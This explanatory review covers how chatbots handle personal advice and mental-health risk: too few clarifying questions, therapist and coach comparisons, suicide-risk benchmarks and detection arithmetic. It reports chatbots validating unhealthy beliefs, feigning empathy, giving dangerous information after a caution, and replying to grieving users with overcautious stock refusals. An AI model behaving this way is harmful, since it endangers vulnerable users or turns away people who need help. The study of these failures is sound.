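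For questions of fact, a developer might stop a chatbot from agreeing too readily by training it to favour textbooks over users' claims. In personal advice, however, the user is usually the only source of information. If a man seeking help with missed deadlines objects that he was never late before his wife left, a chatbot trained to hold to its original advice may keep discussing time management, even though his objection is evidence a counsellor would have asked for.

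## Advice given on one person's account, without enough questions

Even a chatbot that never flatters anyone has only the user's typed account to work from. Human advisers usually fill the gaps in a person's account by asking questions before they advise. General chatbots often answer straight away, so they can give sensible advice about the wrong problem.

### A request for a stricter schedule

In an invented example, a woman tells a chatbot that she is behind on her goals for the year, which are to finish an accounting course, run three times a week and write every morning. She mentions that she has been sleeping badly and has lost interest in most of these goals, so she wants a much stricter schedule to catch up.

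A chatbot answering directly would typically sympathise and then set out a timetable in which she gets up at 5.30 to write, runs on alternate days, studies accounting for two hours after dinner and puts her phone away at ten to help her sleep. It might add a tip about tracking habits and offer a printable version. Each suggestion is reasonable, and she gets what she asked for.

The timetable assumes, as she does, that her problem is a lack of discipline. A coach would treat that as one possible explanation and ask questions whose answers could change the advice:

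- When did she last keep up, and what has changed since? If her father fell ill in March and she visits him every evening, no timetable will create the missing hours.
- Whose goals are they? If she took the accounting course to please her employer and dreads the job it leads to, she may do better to drop it than to schedule it.
- What has she already tried? After three abandoned schedules, a fourth is likely to give her one more failure to blame herself for.
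- How long has she slept badly, and has she also lost interest in friends, food or music? A few bad nights call for rest. If both problems have lasted for weeks, they may be signs of depression, and a coach should suggest that she see a doctor. Getting up at 5.30 could also cut her sleep further.

The user may just have had a busy month and want a plan. If so, a direct answer is best and questions would waste her time, but the chatbot has to ask to find out.

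### Why chatbots answer first

A language model can produce a question as easily as an answer, but training probably makes answers more likely. When a rater compares a timetable with a question about the user's sleep, the timetable looks more helpful because the rater never sees the conversation the question would have started.

Chatbots may also fail to ask questions because they don't keep track of what information they are missing. *The Severance Problem* (Litvak and Liu, 2026) distinguishes between lacking facts about the user and being unaware that those facts exist. A chatbot advising on a job offer may ask about the salary and the commute, but it is less likely to ask whether the user's partner has just lost a job or whether a child dreads changing schools.

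Researchers tested five models with 30 requests for advice and 10 fictional people. For each request, they listed facts that a good answer would use or ask about, including some that would make ordinary advice unsafe, such as a heart condition in someone who wants to train for a marathon. Only the automated grader saw these lists. When the models saw only the request, they raised about two relevant unknowns per reply. The researchers then added a short outline of six areas of a person's life (body, time, consequences, history, other roles and feelings), each marked as unknown. The count roughly doubled, to between 3.5 and 5.8 depending on the model. Harmful advice also became rarer in all five models, though in one it fell only from 14.3% of replies to 10.3%.

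In this test, models with memory features, which supply facts about the user, raised fewer unknowns than models with no information at all. They also made things up in 3.7% to 11.7% of replies, compared with 1% or less without memory. One fictional user, a 67-year-old who had survived prostate cancer, wanted a letter telling his doctor that he was giving up vaccines. With memory alone, the model mentioned the cancer but still wrote the letter. With the outline added, it withheld the letter and asked whether his cancer specialist had given an opinion.

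Litvak and Liu emphasise this blind spot, but their figures also show that memory made harmful advice rarer in every model and raised usefulness ratings. A chatbot with memory of its user probably gives better advice overall, though it is less likely to ask for missing information. The scores for raising unknowns somewhat overstate the outline's benefit, because the outline prompts the models to do exactly what the grader counted. The fall in harmful advice is better evidence that the outline helped.

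The same experiment supports the suspicion about training. When both versions had memory, the first replies from the version that asked more questions scored about 0.2 points lower on the grader's five-point usefulness scale. After the models received answers to their questions and replied again, that version scored higher. A developer who compares only first replies could therefore reject the version that gives better advice.

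Users seem more patient than this kind of rating implies. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran four studies in which 163 people asked chatbots their own health questions. Participants valued being asked for context, even when it delayed the answer by several turns, and the questions drew out details they might not have volunteered or known to share. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), another study of health conversations, describes users who typed single words or changed the subject without explanation. They received a lot of information and had to judge for themselves how urgent their situation was.

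### Therapists and chatbots given the same messages

The most direct comparison of how many questions professionals and chatbots ask is *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote two fictional cases of five or six messages each. In one, the client is torn between a girlfriend and the family's wishes. In the other, the client describes depression and social anxiety and later mentions suicide. Seventeen licensed therapists typed replies to each message as if texting a real person, and the researchers sent the same messages to seven chatbots. They then counted what the therapists and chatbots did in each reply, including asking questions.

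| Average overall | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Concrete suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Explanations of psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirmations | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassurances | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Words written | 393 | 1,415 |

Therapists made about two requests for detail for every suggestion, and the chatbots did roughly the reverse. Some of this comes from length, since the chatbots wrote more than three times as much. Per hundred words, the chatbots made fewer suggestions than the therapists (about 0.5 against 0.8), but they asked for detail only about a seventh as often, so the shortage of questions is the firmer finding.

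The therapists then read conversations from three of the chatbots and pointed out questions the chatbots should have asked. One remarked that nobody knew whether the client had met the girlfriend last week or three years ago. The chatbot Pi had still told the client that they deserved someone who "respects and supports" them, and another therapist thought this might be unfair to the girlfriend. In the second case, chatbots mentioned social anxiety after only two messages. Half of the therapists liked the gentle wording, and the other half objected that it sounded like a diagnosis made without enough information.

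They also praised the chatbots for validating feelings and reflecting back what the client had said. But all of them noted how much advice the chatbots gave, and they often found it too directive or too generic. For instance, a suggestion to reason with the parents may be useless in a family where nobody argues with the father.

The study's set-up may exaggerate the gap. The client's next message was the same whatever anyone replied, so a therapist who asked a question never got an answer and may have asked again. Only three of the seven chatbots were general-purpose (the May 2024 versions of GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet), and the averages appear to include the companion chatbots.

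Newer models do better in some respects. *Psychological support for depression and anxiety across chronic illness contexts* (Xiao, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests of ChatGPT running GPT-5.5 Instant, Gemini 3.6 Flash and the Chinese chatbot Doubao. The researchers wrote 20 messages from fictional patients with type 2 diabetes or chronic hives and had raters judge each chatbot's first reply. All three chatbots recognised distress well, but they differed in how far they took the illness into account. Raters judged 90% of ChatGPT's replies appropriate, 75% of Gemini's and 55% of Doubao's. They judged all 24 replies to mild depression or anxiety appropriate, compared with 14 of the 24 replies to moderate cases. Each test ended after one reply, so the study can't show whether the chatbots would have gone on to ask the right questions.

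### When counsellors set up the chatbot themselves

A user might try to fix the problem by telling the chatbot to behave like a counsellor. For *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) spent 18 months at Brown University observing seven peer counsellors trained in cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The counsellors instructed GPT, Claude and Llama models to follow the therapy's methods, tested the instructions in 110 sessions about their own concerns, and met weekly to discuss what went wrong.

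The researchers also took public transcripts of sessions between clients and human counsellors and had a model write the counsellor's replies. Three licensed psychologists reviewed 27 of these simulated sessions. The team identified 15 ethical risks from both sources and sorted them into five groups.

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Lack of contextual adaptation | Applying one method rigidly; dismissing the user's experience |
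| Poor therapeutic collaboration | Lecturing at length; imposing solutions; validating unhealthy beliefs; wrongly implying that users cause their own problems |
| Deceptive empathy | Using phrases such as "I understand"; posing as a companion |
| Unfair discrimination | Gender bias; cultural bias; religious bias |
| Lack of safety and crisis management | Leaving users who can't spot errors worse off; mishandling crises; not recognising its limits and referring; abandoning users who raise sensitive topics |

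Several of these risks arise when a chatbot gives advice before asking enough questions. One psychologist said a model "imposed solutions without asking for additional context". Over several sessions, a model classified completely different thoughts as black-and-white thinking, a standard category in cognitive behavioural therapy. In another case, a client from the Global South was sad because they had broken family rules and hurt their mother. The model replied that the client's worth did not depend on other people's words or actions, which missed what was troubling them. A human counsellor could have asked what the rules meant to the client.

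The counsellors could often correct the model because they knew what good practice looks like, but the woman who asks for a stricter schedule may not know this. She might follow the timetable for a week, fail, and conclude that she needs an even stricter one.

Iftikhar and colleagues list kinds of failure but do not report how often each occurs. They gathered their evidence in 2023 and 2024, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. The models were also instructed to follow one therapy, which may have caused some of the rigidity. The study did not compare the models with humans. An earlier study from the same group, *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), did, and it found that human peer counsellors also mishandled problems beyond their training. For many chatbot users, the available alternative may be closer to a volunteer with limited training than to a psychologist.

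### Why readers often rate a chatbot's advice higher

Even so, people who compare written advice often prefer the chatbot's. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum for people who want more self-discipline. Raters with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, compared highly rated comments with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5, without knowing which was which. They ranked both models' replies above even the top-rated comments, and by a wider margin when asked about long-term benefit.

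In *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025), 830 people read replies that either ChatGPT or one of 13 therapists had written to short descriptions of couples' problems. Participants could rarely tell the two apart, and they generally rated ChatGPT's replies higher on key principles of therapy.

The models write clearly, warmly and at length, which is most of what a person needs for many everyday problems. A user whose alternative is a blunt comment from a stranger on Reddit, who also has only one post to go on, may well be better off with the chatbot.

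But the raters had read the same post as the model. If the writer left out a month of bad sleep, neither the raters nor the model knew, and a teacher and a fitness coach would both rate a well-organised timetable highly. The ratings of long-term benefit were predictions, since nobody followed the advice and reported back. Kumar and colleagues had also removed distressing posts, so their result applies to everyday self-discipline.

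The format also puts anyone who would normally start with a question at a disadvantage. PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* points out that isolated replies reveal little about whether a chatbot can manage a whole session and adjust to the client. Quartz (2026) adds that the readers in the couples study had no stake in the answers. They could enjoy a warm reply without having to try its advice with a spouse.

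In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), an exploratory study, evaluators scored advice on money and health from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a seven-point safety scale. When the user was highly vulnerable, evaluators who didn't know the user's circumstances rated the advice 5 (safe), while those who did rated the same advice 3 (somewhat unsafe). Requests that included the details users would realistically disclose did not solve the problem. Users seem to leave out much of what matters, so an adviser has to ask for it.

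### Whether AI coaches help people reach their goals

Randomised trials of coaching avoid some of these weaknesses because they record what people did after receiving the advice. So far they have tested chatbots designed as coaches. Stellenbosch Business School's *Yes, both human and chatbot coaches can help people* describes one called Vici, which asked users about the importance, feasibility and impact of their goals. Users later reported their progress, reflected on obstacles and changed their approach where necessary. Over 10 months, Vici's users made more progress on their goals than a control group did, as did the clients of human coaches in an equivalent trial. Because the two trials were separate, they can't show which kind of coach was better.

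de Haan, Terblanche and Nowack (2026), in *A randomised controlled comparison*, put both kinds into one trial. They assigned 114 managers, nearly all from one international education company, to a human coach, a coaching chatbot or a waiting list. The human coaches offered four weekly hours by video. The chatbot worked by text on WhatsApp, following a coaching script while a language model worded the questions to suit the conversation.

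After a month, managers with human coaches rated their success on their first goal 0.63 standard deviations higher than those on the waiting list. Those with the chatbot rated theirs 0.20 higher than the waiting list, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results for the second goal were similar, at 0.75 and 0.22.

This is good evidence for human coaching but weaker evidence that the chatbot did nothing. The researchers chose the group sizes to detect an effect of about 0.7, so they would probably have missed a small benefit. Twelve of the 37 people in the chatbot group never used it, and four of those asked for a human coach instead. The group averaged roughly an hour and a half with the chatbot, in fewer than five sessions of about 18 minutes each, compared with the four hours on offer from a human. Among the 25 who used the chatbot, the effect on the first goal was 0.42,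 which was not statistically significant. People who persist with a chatbot may be more motivated to begin with. The managers knew that some of their colleagues had human coaches, which may have discouraged some of them from using the chatbot.

A larger trial suggests that questions account for much of the benefit. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) reports on 517 people assigned to a career coach called Leon (which ran on Claude Sonnet), to a written questionnaire covering much the same topics, or to no support. Two weeks later, Leon's users had made more progress than people with no support, by 0.33 standard deviations, but not significantly more than those who filled in the questionnaire. They did feel more accountable to someone, and the analysis suggests that this feeling helped them. *Human 2.0?* (Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky, 2026)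 describes a similar result among students, where a structured survey prompted reflection about as well as an AI did.

None of these trials tested what happens when someone opens ChatGPT and asks for a schedule. Leon ran on the same family of models as an ordinary Claude chat, but its designers made it ask about a user's goals before helping with them. A general chatbot lacks that structure unless the user knows to request it, so its results could be worse. They could also be better than the WhatsApp coach's, since a chatbot without a script can discuss whatever turns out to matter to the user. Vannoy and colleagues likewise caution against applying results from structured AI dialogues to informal use.

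Adding a human coach to an AI one may also help. Stanford's business school reports that customers of the weight-loss app HealthifyMe lost about 5 pounds in three months with both kinds of coach and a little under 3 with the AI alone. If customers chose their own plans, those with a human coach may already have been more motivated to lose weight.

### When a coach should stop coaching

Coaching bodies expect their members to keep checking whether coaching is the right kind of help. In its *Coaching competence framework* (2022), the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP) asks coaches to assess this with the client throughout the work and to arrange a referral where necessary. The International Coaching Federation (ICF), which accredits coaches, treats referral in its *Client Referral* (2024) as an ethical responsibility when a client's needs fall outside the coach's expertise.

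ICF's longer guide, *Referring a Client to Therapy*, covers the signs that a client needs other help, how to make the referral and how to follow it up. Under the ICF definition quoted in AoEC's *Referring Clients*, the coach is supposed to invite the client to discuss a referral, work out options with them and help them act, for example by making an appointment. *When and How to Refer a Client to Therapy* (Hullinger and DiGirolamo, 2018) lists support groups, mentors and specialist coaches, as well as therapists, as possible referrals.

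ICF's *Artificial Intelligence Coaching Framework and Standards* (2024) extends some of these expectations to software. The version for stakeholders includes standards on access to a human coach and on indicators of mental health risk. In a summary, ICF (2024) says that AI coaches should be upfront about limits such as not handling mental health issues. ICF wrote these standards for people who build, buy or use AI coaching. The makers of general chatbots don't sell them as coaches, and the woman with the schedule never settled what hers would and wouldn't help with. It can go from her timetable to her sleep to her low mood without reaching a point where it should stop and refer her under its own terms.

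## Warning signs that chatbots miss

A chatbot can stop coaching and refer someone only if it detects that something is wrong. A warning sign is anything a user says, openly or indirectly, that would make a professional check for danger or illness. When the man with the missed deadlines writes that he doesn't see the point of going on, a chatbot might ask about suicide, as a counsellor would, or it might treat the remark as frustration with work and suggest a lighter schedule.

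Current chatbots rarely miss a danger that a user states openly. They do worse when the user only hints at it, and many respond without asking questions to find out how serious it is.

### From the user's message to the reply

Detection starts with what the user types, and the software can recognise danger there in two ways.

The first is through the language model itself. Developers train it on examples of distressed messages and good replies, so that it is more likely to answer similar messages with care and a referral. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work described in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) by writing ideal replies, rating the model's replies or advising the company. The only sign that a model trained this way has recognized danger is what it writes, because it doesn't produce a separate assessment of the user's safety.

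The second way is a classifier, a separate program that sorts text into categories. It might give each message a score for suicide risk, and the developer chooses the score at which the program raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more people in danger but raises more false alarms.

Finally, the software has to produce a suitable reply. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) lists measures ChatGPT already had in September 2025, including empathetic replies that direct users to professional help, referrals to suicide hotlines and automatic blocking of replies that break safety rules. That month, OpenAI began passing some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the company said this model applied its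 safety guidelines more consistently.

Some systems also notify another person, but these alerts can fail too. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report on one such failure.

### Open, indirect and scattered signs

Almost any system can recognise an open statement such as "I'm thinking of killing myself" from the words alone. Other warning signs are indirect, such as "They'd all be better off without me", or a factual question that most people ask out of curiosity but a few ask because they are planning to harm themselves. The words in indirect messages also appear in many harmless conversations, so a system that reacted to those words every time would constantly raise false alarms.

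Other signs appear only across several messages. Suppose a user asks on Monday how to find a new home for his dog and on Wednesday how to write a will, then mentions on Friday that he feels calm for the first time in months. Each message is ordinary, but a counsellor who had heard all three would ask about suicide. A chatbot that has no memory of earlier conversations can't connect the three messages.

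In May 2026 OpenAI described a partial remedy called safety summaries, which give the model relevant earlier context. Clinicians advised on when to create a summary and how long the model should consider it. NeuronFeed reports that in OpenAI's own tests, safe replies about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% when the signs were spread across several conversations. These gains are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

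A warning sign can also appear within an everyday request. The woman who wanted a stricter schedule mentioned her bad sleep and loss of interest in passing, and her request for a timetable was easy for the chatbot to answer. Eating disorders are especially easy to miss this way, because a request for help with a harmful diet can sound like a request for help with self-discipline.

The company mpathic tested six major models on suicide risk and eating disorders. For the suicide test, 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns. The eating disorder test included indirect signs that users presented as dieting, discipline, fitness or improving their health. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases.

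### Tests with single messages

Miner and colleagues reported in 2016 that smartphone voice assistants responded inconsistently to statements about suicide and violence. In 2025, a Stanford-led team, Moore and colleagues, tested whether language models could safely replace therapists. In one case, a user mentioned losing a job and then asked a factual question that, in that context, suggested a suicide plan. Some chatbots sympathized about the job and then answered the question.

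*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of failure on a larger scale. The researchers drew 2,046 messages at random from about 240,000 in public collections of counselling transcripts, forum posts and chatbot conversations. An automated grader labelled each message as one of six kinds of crisis, such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm or acute anxiety, or as "no crisis". Five models then answered each message three times, and the grader scored every reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

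| Model | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.26% | at most 1.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 17.51% |

The overall rates look low partly because 60% of the messages showed no crisis, so the self-harm column better shows what a person in danger might receive. Grok 4 Fast often began its harmful replies with a caution but then gave the dangerous information.

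All five models had trouble with indirect messages, especially requests for information. They tended to answer these neutrally and accurately, and made little or no attempt to find out why the user was asking. Yet models could label the same kind of message as a sign of crisis when researchers asked them to classify it. A model that can recognise danger can therefore still fail to do so when answering a user, probably because it focuses on the question unless it is told to look for a crisis.

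The experts often disagreed about what counted as a crisis. When one of them labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another labelled the same message "no crisis" about half the time. The researchers chose GPT-4o mini as the grader because its labels came closest to the experts'. It was also one of the five models tested, but it scored its own replies lowest on average, so bias in its own favour is unlikely to explain the results. A more serious limit is that several of the five are small, cheap versions, which may perform worse than the models people normally use in an app.

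How people reach a model also matters. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared five chatbots on their public websites with the same models reached through programming interfaces, which other companies use to build models into their own products and researchers often use for tests. In March 2026 the team sent each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times to each chatbot by each route, producing 30,000 replies. Thirteen clinicians had earlier rated how risky it would be to answer each question directly.

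For questions in the highest risk category, the models answered directly 24.8% of the time through the programming interfaces and 4.6% of the time on the public websites. In the next-highest category, they did so 80.1% and 48.4% of the time. Companies evidently add protections to their own products that the bare models lack. Gemini was an exception and answered directly slightly more often on its website than through the interface (76.7% against 71.0% across all questions).

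Tests through programming interfaces, which include most tests in this field, may therefore make the public chatbots look more dangerous than they are. But 48.4% is still a large share for questions that clinicians considered high-risk. A direct answer isn't always harmful, since some of these questions ask for statistics that a student might need. About two-thirds of the direct answers to questions in the top two categories also included a referral to a crisis service or a professional. Cantor and colleagues recorded only whether the chatbot answered, not how much harm each answer could do.

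### Tests with whole conversations

Newer tests use simulated users to see what a chatbot asks next. Researchers instruct a language model to play a person with a given problem and have it talk with the chatbot. The two exchange messages for 10 or 20 turns, and then people or an automated grader score the conversation.

VERA-MH is one such test, covering suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked whether VERA-MH's automated scores match clinicians' ratings. Most of the team work at Spring Health, a mental health company. They generated 90 conversations between simulated users and three models (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro), and three clinicians independently rated each one.

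Clinicians found that the chatbot had missed a sign of risk in only 4 of 270 ratings (1.5%). But in 144 ratings (53.3%), they found that it had failed to ask clearly whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. Some of the rated conversations involved no risk and didn't need this question, so the failure rate among users at risk was higher. The clinicians also found that the chatbot had not named a specific crisis service open at all hours in 15.2% of ratings, and that it had diagnosed the user with a mental health condition in 10%.

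A chatbot that detects danger but only expresses concern and gives a phone number, without asking any questions, hasn't assessed how serious the danger is. A counsellor would question the man with the missed deadlines and use his answers to decide whether he needs a crisis team that night or an appointment next week.

The clinicians agreed with one another fairly well, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The automated grader agreed with their majority view at 0.81. However, the four grading models tested caught only 77% to 85% of the behaviour that most clinicians considered potentially very harmful. When clinicians disagreed, they most often split between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which suggests that they sometimes had quite different ideas of a good reply.

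The largest comparison so far, *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, September 2026), tested 33 models from 14 providers with various instructions and settings, 125 combinations in all. Each combination talked to the same 200 simulated users for up to 20 turns. Of these users, 160 were at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or several of these, and 40 were not at risk. The researchers started from accounts by people with experience of these problems when writing the cases.

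K-Bench separately scores recognizing risk and exploring it, which means asking about things like the history of the problem, how immediate the danger is and what protects the person. Across all 125 combinations, the average score out of 100 was 99.8 for recognition and 79.9 for exploration. Exploration scores ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. Many models that scored low on exploration did well on supportive conversation, so a friendly tone did not reliably indicate that a model explored risk well.

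These results fit those from VERA-MH. Both tests found that chatbots are much better at recognising risk than at finding out more about it, perhaps because they tend to answer before asking questions. The two scales aren't comparable, though, because VERA-MH gives its worst rating when a chatbot omits one direct question, while K-Bench averages 11 items and gives partial credit.

K-Bench tested two easy remedies, and neither helped much overall. The first replaced a bare instruction to be "a helpful assistant" with a longer one describing a warm, reflective source of emotional support. This raised the combined score for recognition and exploration in 24 of 61 matched pairs and lowered it in 37. Some weak models improved a great deal, but the average change was close to zero. The second remedy, more reasoning before each reply, raised the score in 9 of 30 pairs and lowered it in 21. This casts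 some doubt on whether it helps to switch distressed users to a reasoning model, although OpenAI's system moved users to a different model rather than simply adding reasoning to the same one.

### How the newest models perform

GPT-5.5 had the best overall score in K-Bench (98.96), and Claude Fable 5 had the best combined score for recognising and exploring risk (96.11). Both are far ahead of the models that gave chatbots a bad reputation in this area. The older GPT-5.2 scored highest on suicide and self-harm, so a newer model isn't better at every task.

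A test of live public chatbots had less reassuring results. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each. Most of the team work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. They simulated six users, from a teenager to an elderly person, who either had suicidal thoughts or had an explicit plan. An automated grader checked for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as playing down the danger, validating a harmful belief or taking the place of professional care.

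GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were the safest, but the grader still found at least one harmful behaviour in 48.3% and 46.7% of their conversations, respectively. GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 instances per conversation and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4, compared with 12 for Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell in between. The companion apps Character.AI and Replika did about as badly as Grok, or worse.

One test gave a score of 99 while another found a fault in nearly half the conversations, partly because a single faulty reply counts against the whole conversation. If a chatbot makes a mistake in 3.3% of its replies, and the mistakes fall at random, about 49% of 20-reply conversations (1 − 0.967^20) will contain at least one. Most of these conversations would have only one faulty reply. The categories of fault also differ in seriousness. Only four of the six experts who reviewed the definitions accepted the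 one for "substituting professional care".

Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI said in October 2026 that its newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. If each reply failed independently of the others, a conversation with 20 replies would contain at least one failure about 18% of the time at the new rate and 95% of the time at the old one. In practice failures probably cluster, so fewer conversations would contain one, but some would contain several. A count of faulty replies is also a poor measure of risks that build up gradually over many turns.

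### What simulated users leave out

The tests depend on how well a language model can play a person in danger. In the VERA-MH study, clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' communication 2.9 out of 5, and some remarked that the users repeated themselves. The researchers had instructed each simulated user to disclose a lot, a moderate amount or very little. The clinicians' impressions matched the instruction in only 36.5% of ratings, though most mismatches were off by one level. If users who were told to disclose very little talked too openly, the test was easier than intended in the cases where risk is hardest to detect.

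Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated users with real people and found that the language overlapped considerably. But the real conversations came from studies that excluded anyone at risk, so the comparison covered only simulated users without risk and can't show that the simulated suicidal users talk like suicidal people. The real users also spoke to a chatbot rather than typing.

A simulated user keeps talking until it reaches the limit the researchers set, and its instructions make it reveal the danger at some point. Real people may deny that anything is wrong, change the subject or close the window. They may also come back a week later in a different mood, but K-Bench covers only single conversations in English. Researchers know how much danger a simulated user is in because they wrote the case, but in real conversations they have no known risk level to check a chatbot's judgment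 against. Even for simulated users, the K-Bench clinicians agreed on the level of suicide risk in only 65.7% of their paired ratings.

Even a perfect score on these tests would show only that a chatbot responded as clinicians think it should. The tests did not measure whether anyone called a hotline, told a friend or stayed alive. Measuring these outcomes would require following real users over time, with their consent and a plan for helping those in danger.

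### How many users show signs of suicidal planning

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so this amounts to about 1.2 million people, the figure that the Australian Psychological Society and many others quoted. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

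To get these shares, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the features of sensitive conversations and looked for those features in real ChatGPT conversations. It called the result an initial analysis and warned that the numbers could "change materially" as its methods improved. The post includes no error rates for the detection system. The 0.15% leaves out people who only hint at a plan, and it may include some who aren't in danger, such as a novelist working on a scene.

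OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a newer share. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) puts weekly users above 900 million but doesn't revise the share. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the old share to the new total and got over 1.35 million people a week. The increase from 1.2 million therefore reflects ChatGPT's growth and doesn't show that suicidal planning has become more common among its users.

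### Missed cases and false alarms

Even a good detector makes many mistakes when what it looks for is rare. Among a million users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) are at risk, a hypothetical detector might catch 90% of those at risk and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else. The 90% and 1% rates are illustrative and don't describe any company's system.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
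| No alert | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The detector misses 150 people at risk. Of its 11,335 alerts, 1,350 are right, which is about 12%. In general, if p is the share of users at risk, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alerts that are right = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Because so few users show warning signs, false alarms outnumber true ones even if only 1% of other users are wrongly flagged. Among 900 million weekly users, the same rates would mean 135,000 missed people and about 9 million false alarms every week. OpenAI compares its system to a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

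A developer can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but then the detector misses more people at risk. Suppose a stricter setting cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 60%. Nearly half of the alerts would then be correct (900 of about 1,900), but the detector would miss 600 people at risk instead of 150.

The same arithmetic makes the 0.15% figure uncertain. A system with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag at least 1% of all users, several times the share OpenAI reported, so the company must have used a much stricter system or corrected its count for errors. Even one false alarm per 1,000 users would account for two-thirds of the 0.15% if OpenAI didn't correct for it. But a stricter system also misses more people, so the true share could be lower or higher.

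A chatbot can make its alerts more accurate by asking flagged users directly whether they are in danger. Suppose it asks all 11,335 of them, and the answers confirm the danger for 80% of those at risk and wrongly suggest it for 10% of the others. That leaves 1,080 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so the share that are correct rises from 12% to 52%. However, the other 270 people at risk deny it or answer vaguely, and a chatbot that took every "no" as final would overlook them. A counsellor faces the same problem, but would keep the possibility in mind and perhaps ask again later.

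### When a chatbot is too cautious

At these rates, most people who trigger an alert aren't in danger. Many are probably sad, exhausted or grieving, and came to talk. Suppose a woman writes that she has cried every evening since her mother died and can't imagine the rest of her life. If the chatbot replies that it can't help with this and gives her a hotline number, she may conclude that her grief is too much even for a machine, and close the window. The chatbot then can't assess whether she is safe, and she may be more guarded the next time she talks to someone.

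Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini often answered messages about suicide by saying it was sorry but couldn't provide the help the person needed, and telling them in general terms to see a professional. About 27% of its replies to these messages received middling scores, often for this reason. The researchers warn that stock replies may make people feel dismissed and discourage them from seeking help again. GPT-5 nano did better by naming specific services, offering simple ways to calm down and telling users it was glad they had reached out.

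Cantor and colleagues found a more extreme case with one of their 30 questions, in which a user reported suicidal thoughts and asked for advice. Grok answered directly all 100 times through the programming interface but never on its public website, where it refused, deflected or gave a generic safety message. On their websites, ChatGPT answered directly 95 times and Claude 100 times. A direct answer is safer in this case because it tells the user where to get help and what to do in the meantime. The protections that reduce dangerous answers can evidently also block useful ones.

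None of these studies measured how many people leave after an over-cautious reply or what happens to them. Developers therefore have much better evidence about missed danger than about the harm of too much caution, and some tests reinforce the imbalance. The VERA-MH scoring guide rates the potential for harm as high for a missed sign of suicide risk but low for a false alarm, which it calls "suboptimal". That is surely right for a single conversation, since a missed sign can end in death. But the worked case has about 67 false alarms for every missed person, so the effect of a clumsy reply on people who are only sad is also worth measuring.

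A chatbot can be cautious without ending the conversation. It can ask the man with the missed deadlines whether he is thinking of suicide. If he says no, and explains that he meant he can't see the point of staying in his job, he has lost only a few seconds and they can go on talking about the job. If he says yes, the chatbot can ask whether he has a plan, encourage him to call someone who can be with him that night, and give him the number of a crisis line.

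## Long conversations that strengthen harmful beliefs and habits

A conversation can do harm even if no single reply looks dangerous. It is usually reasonable to comfort a worried person, accept a sad person's feelings or take an interest in an unusual idea. But a chatbot that does this every evening for a month may help keep someone ill.

### How the loop works

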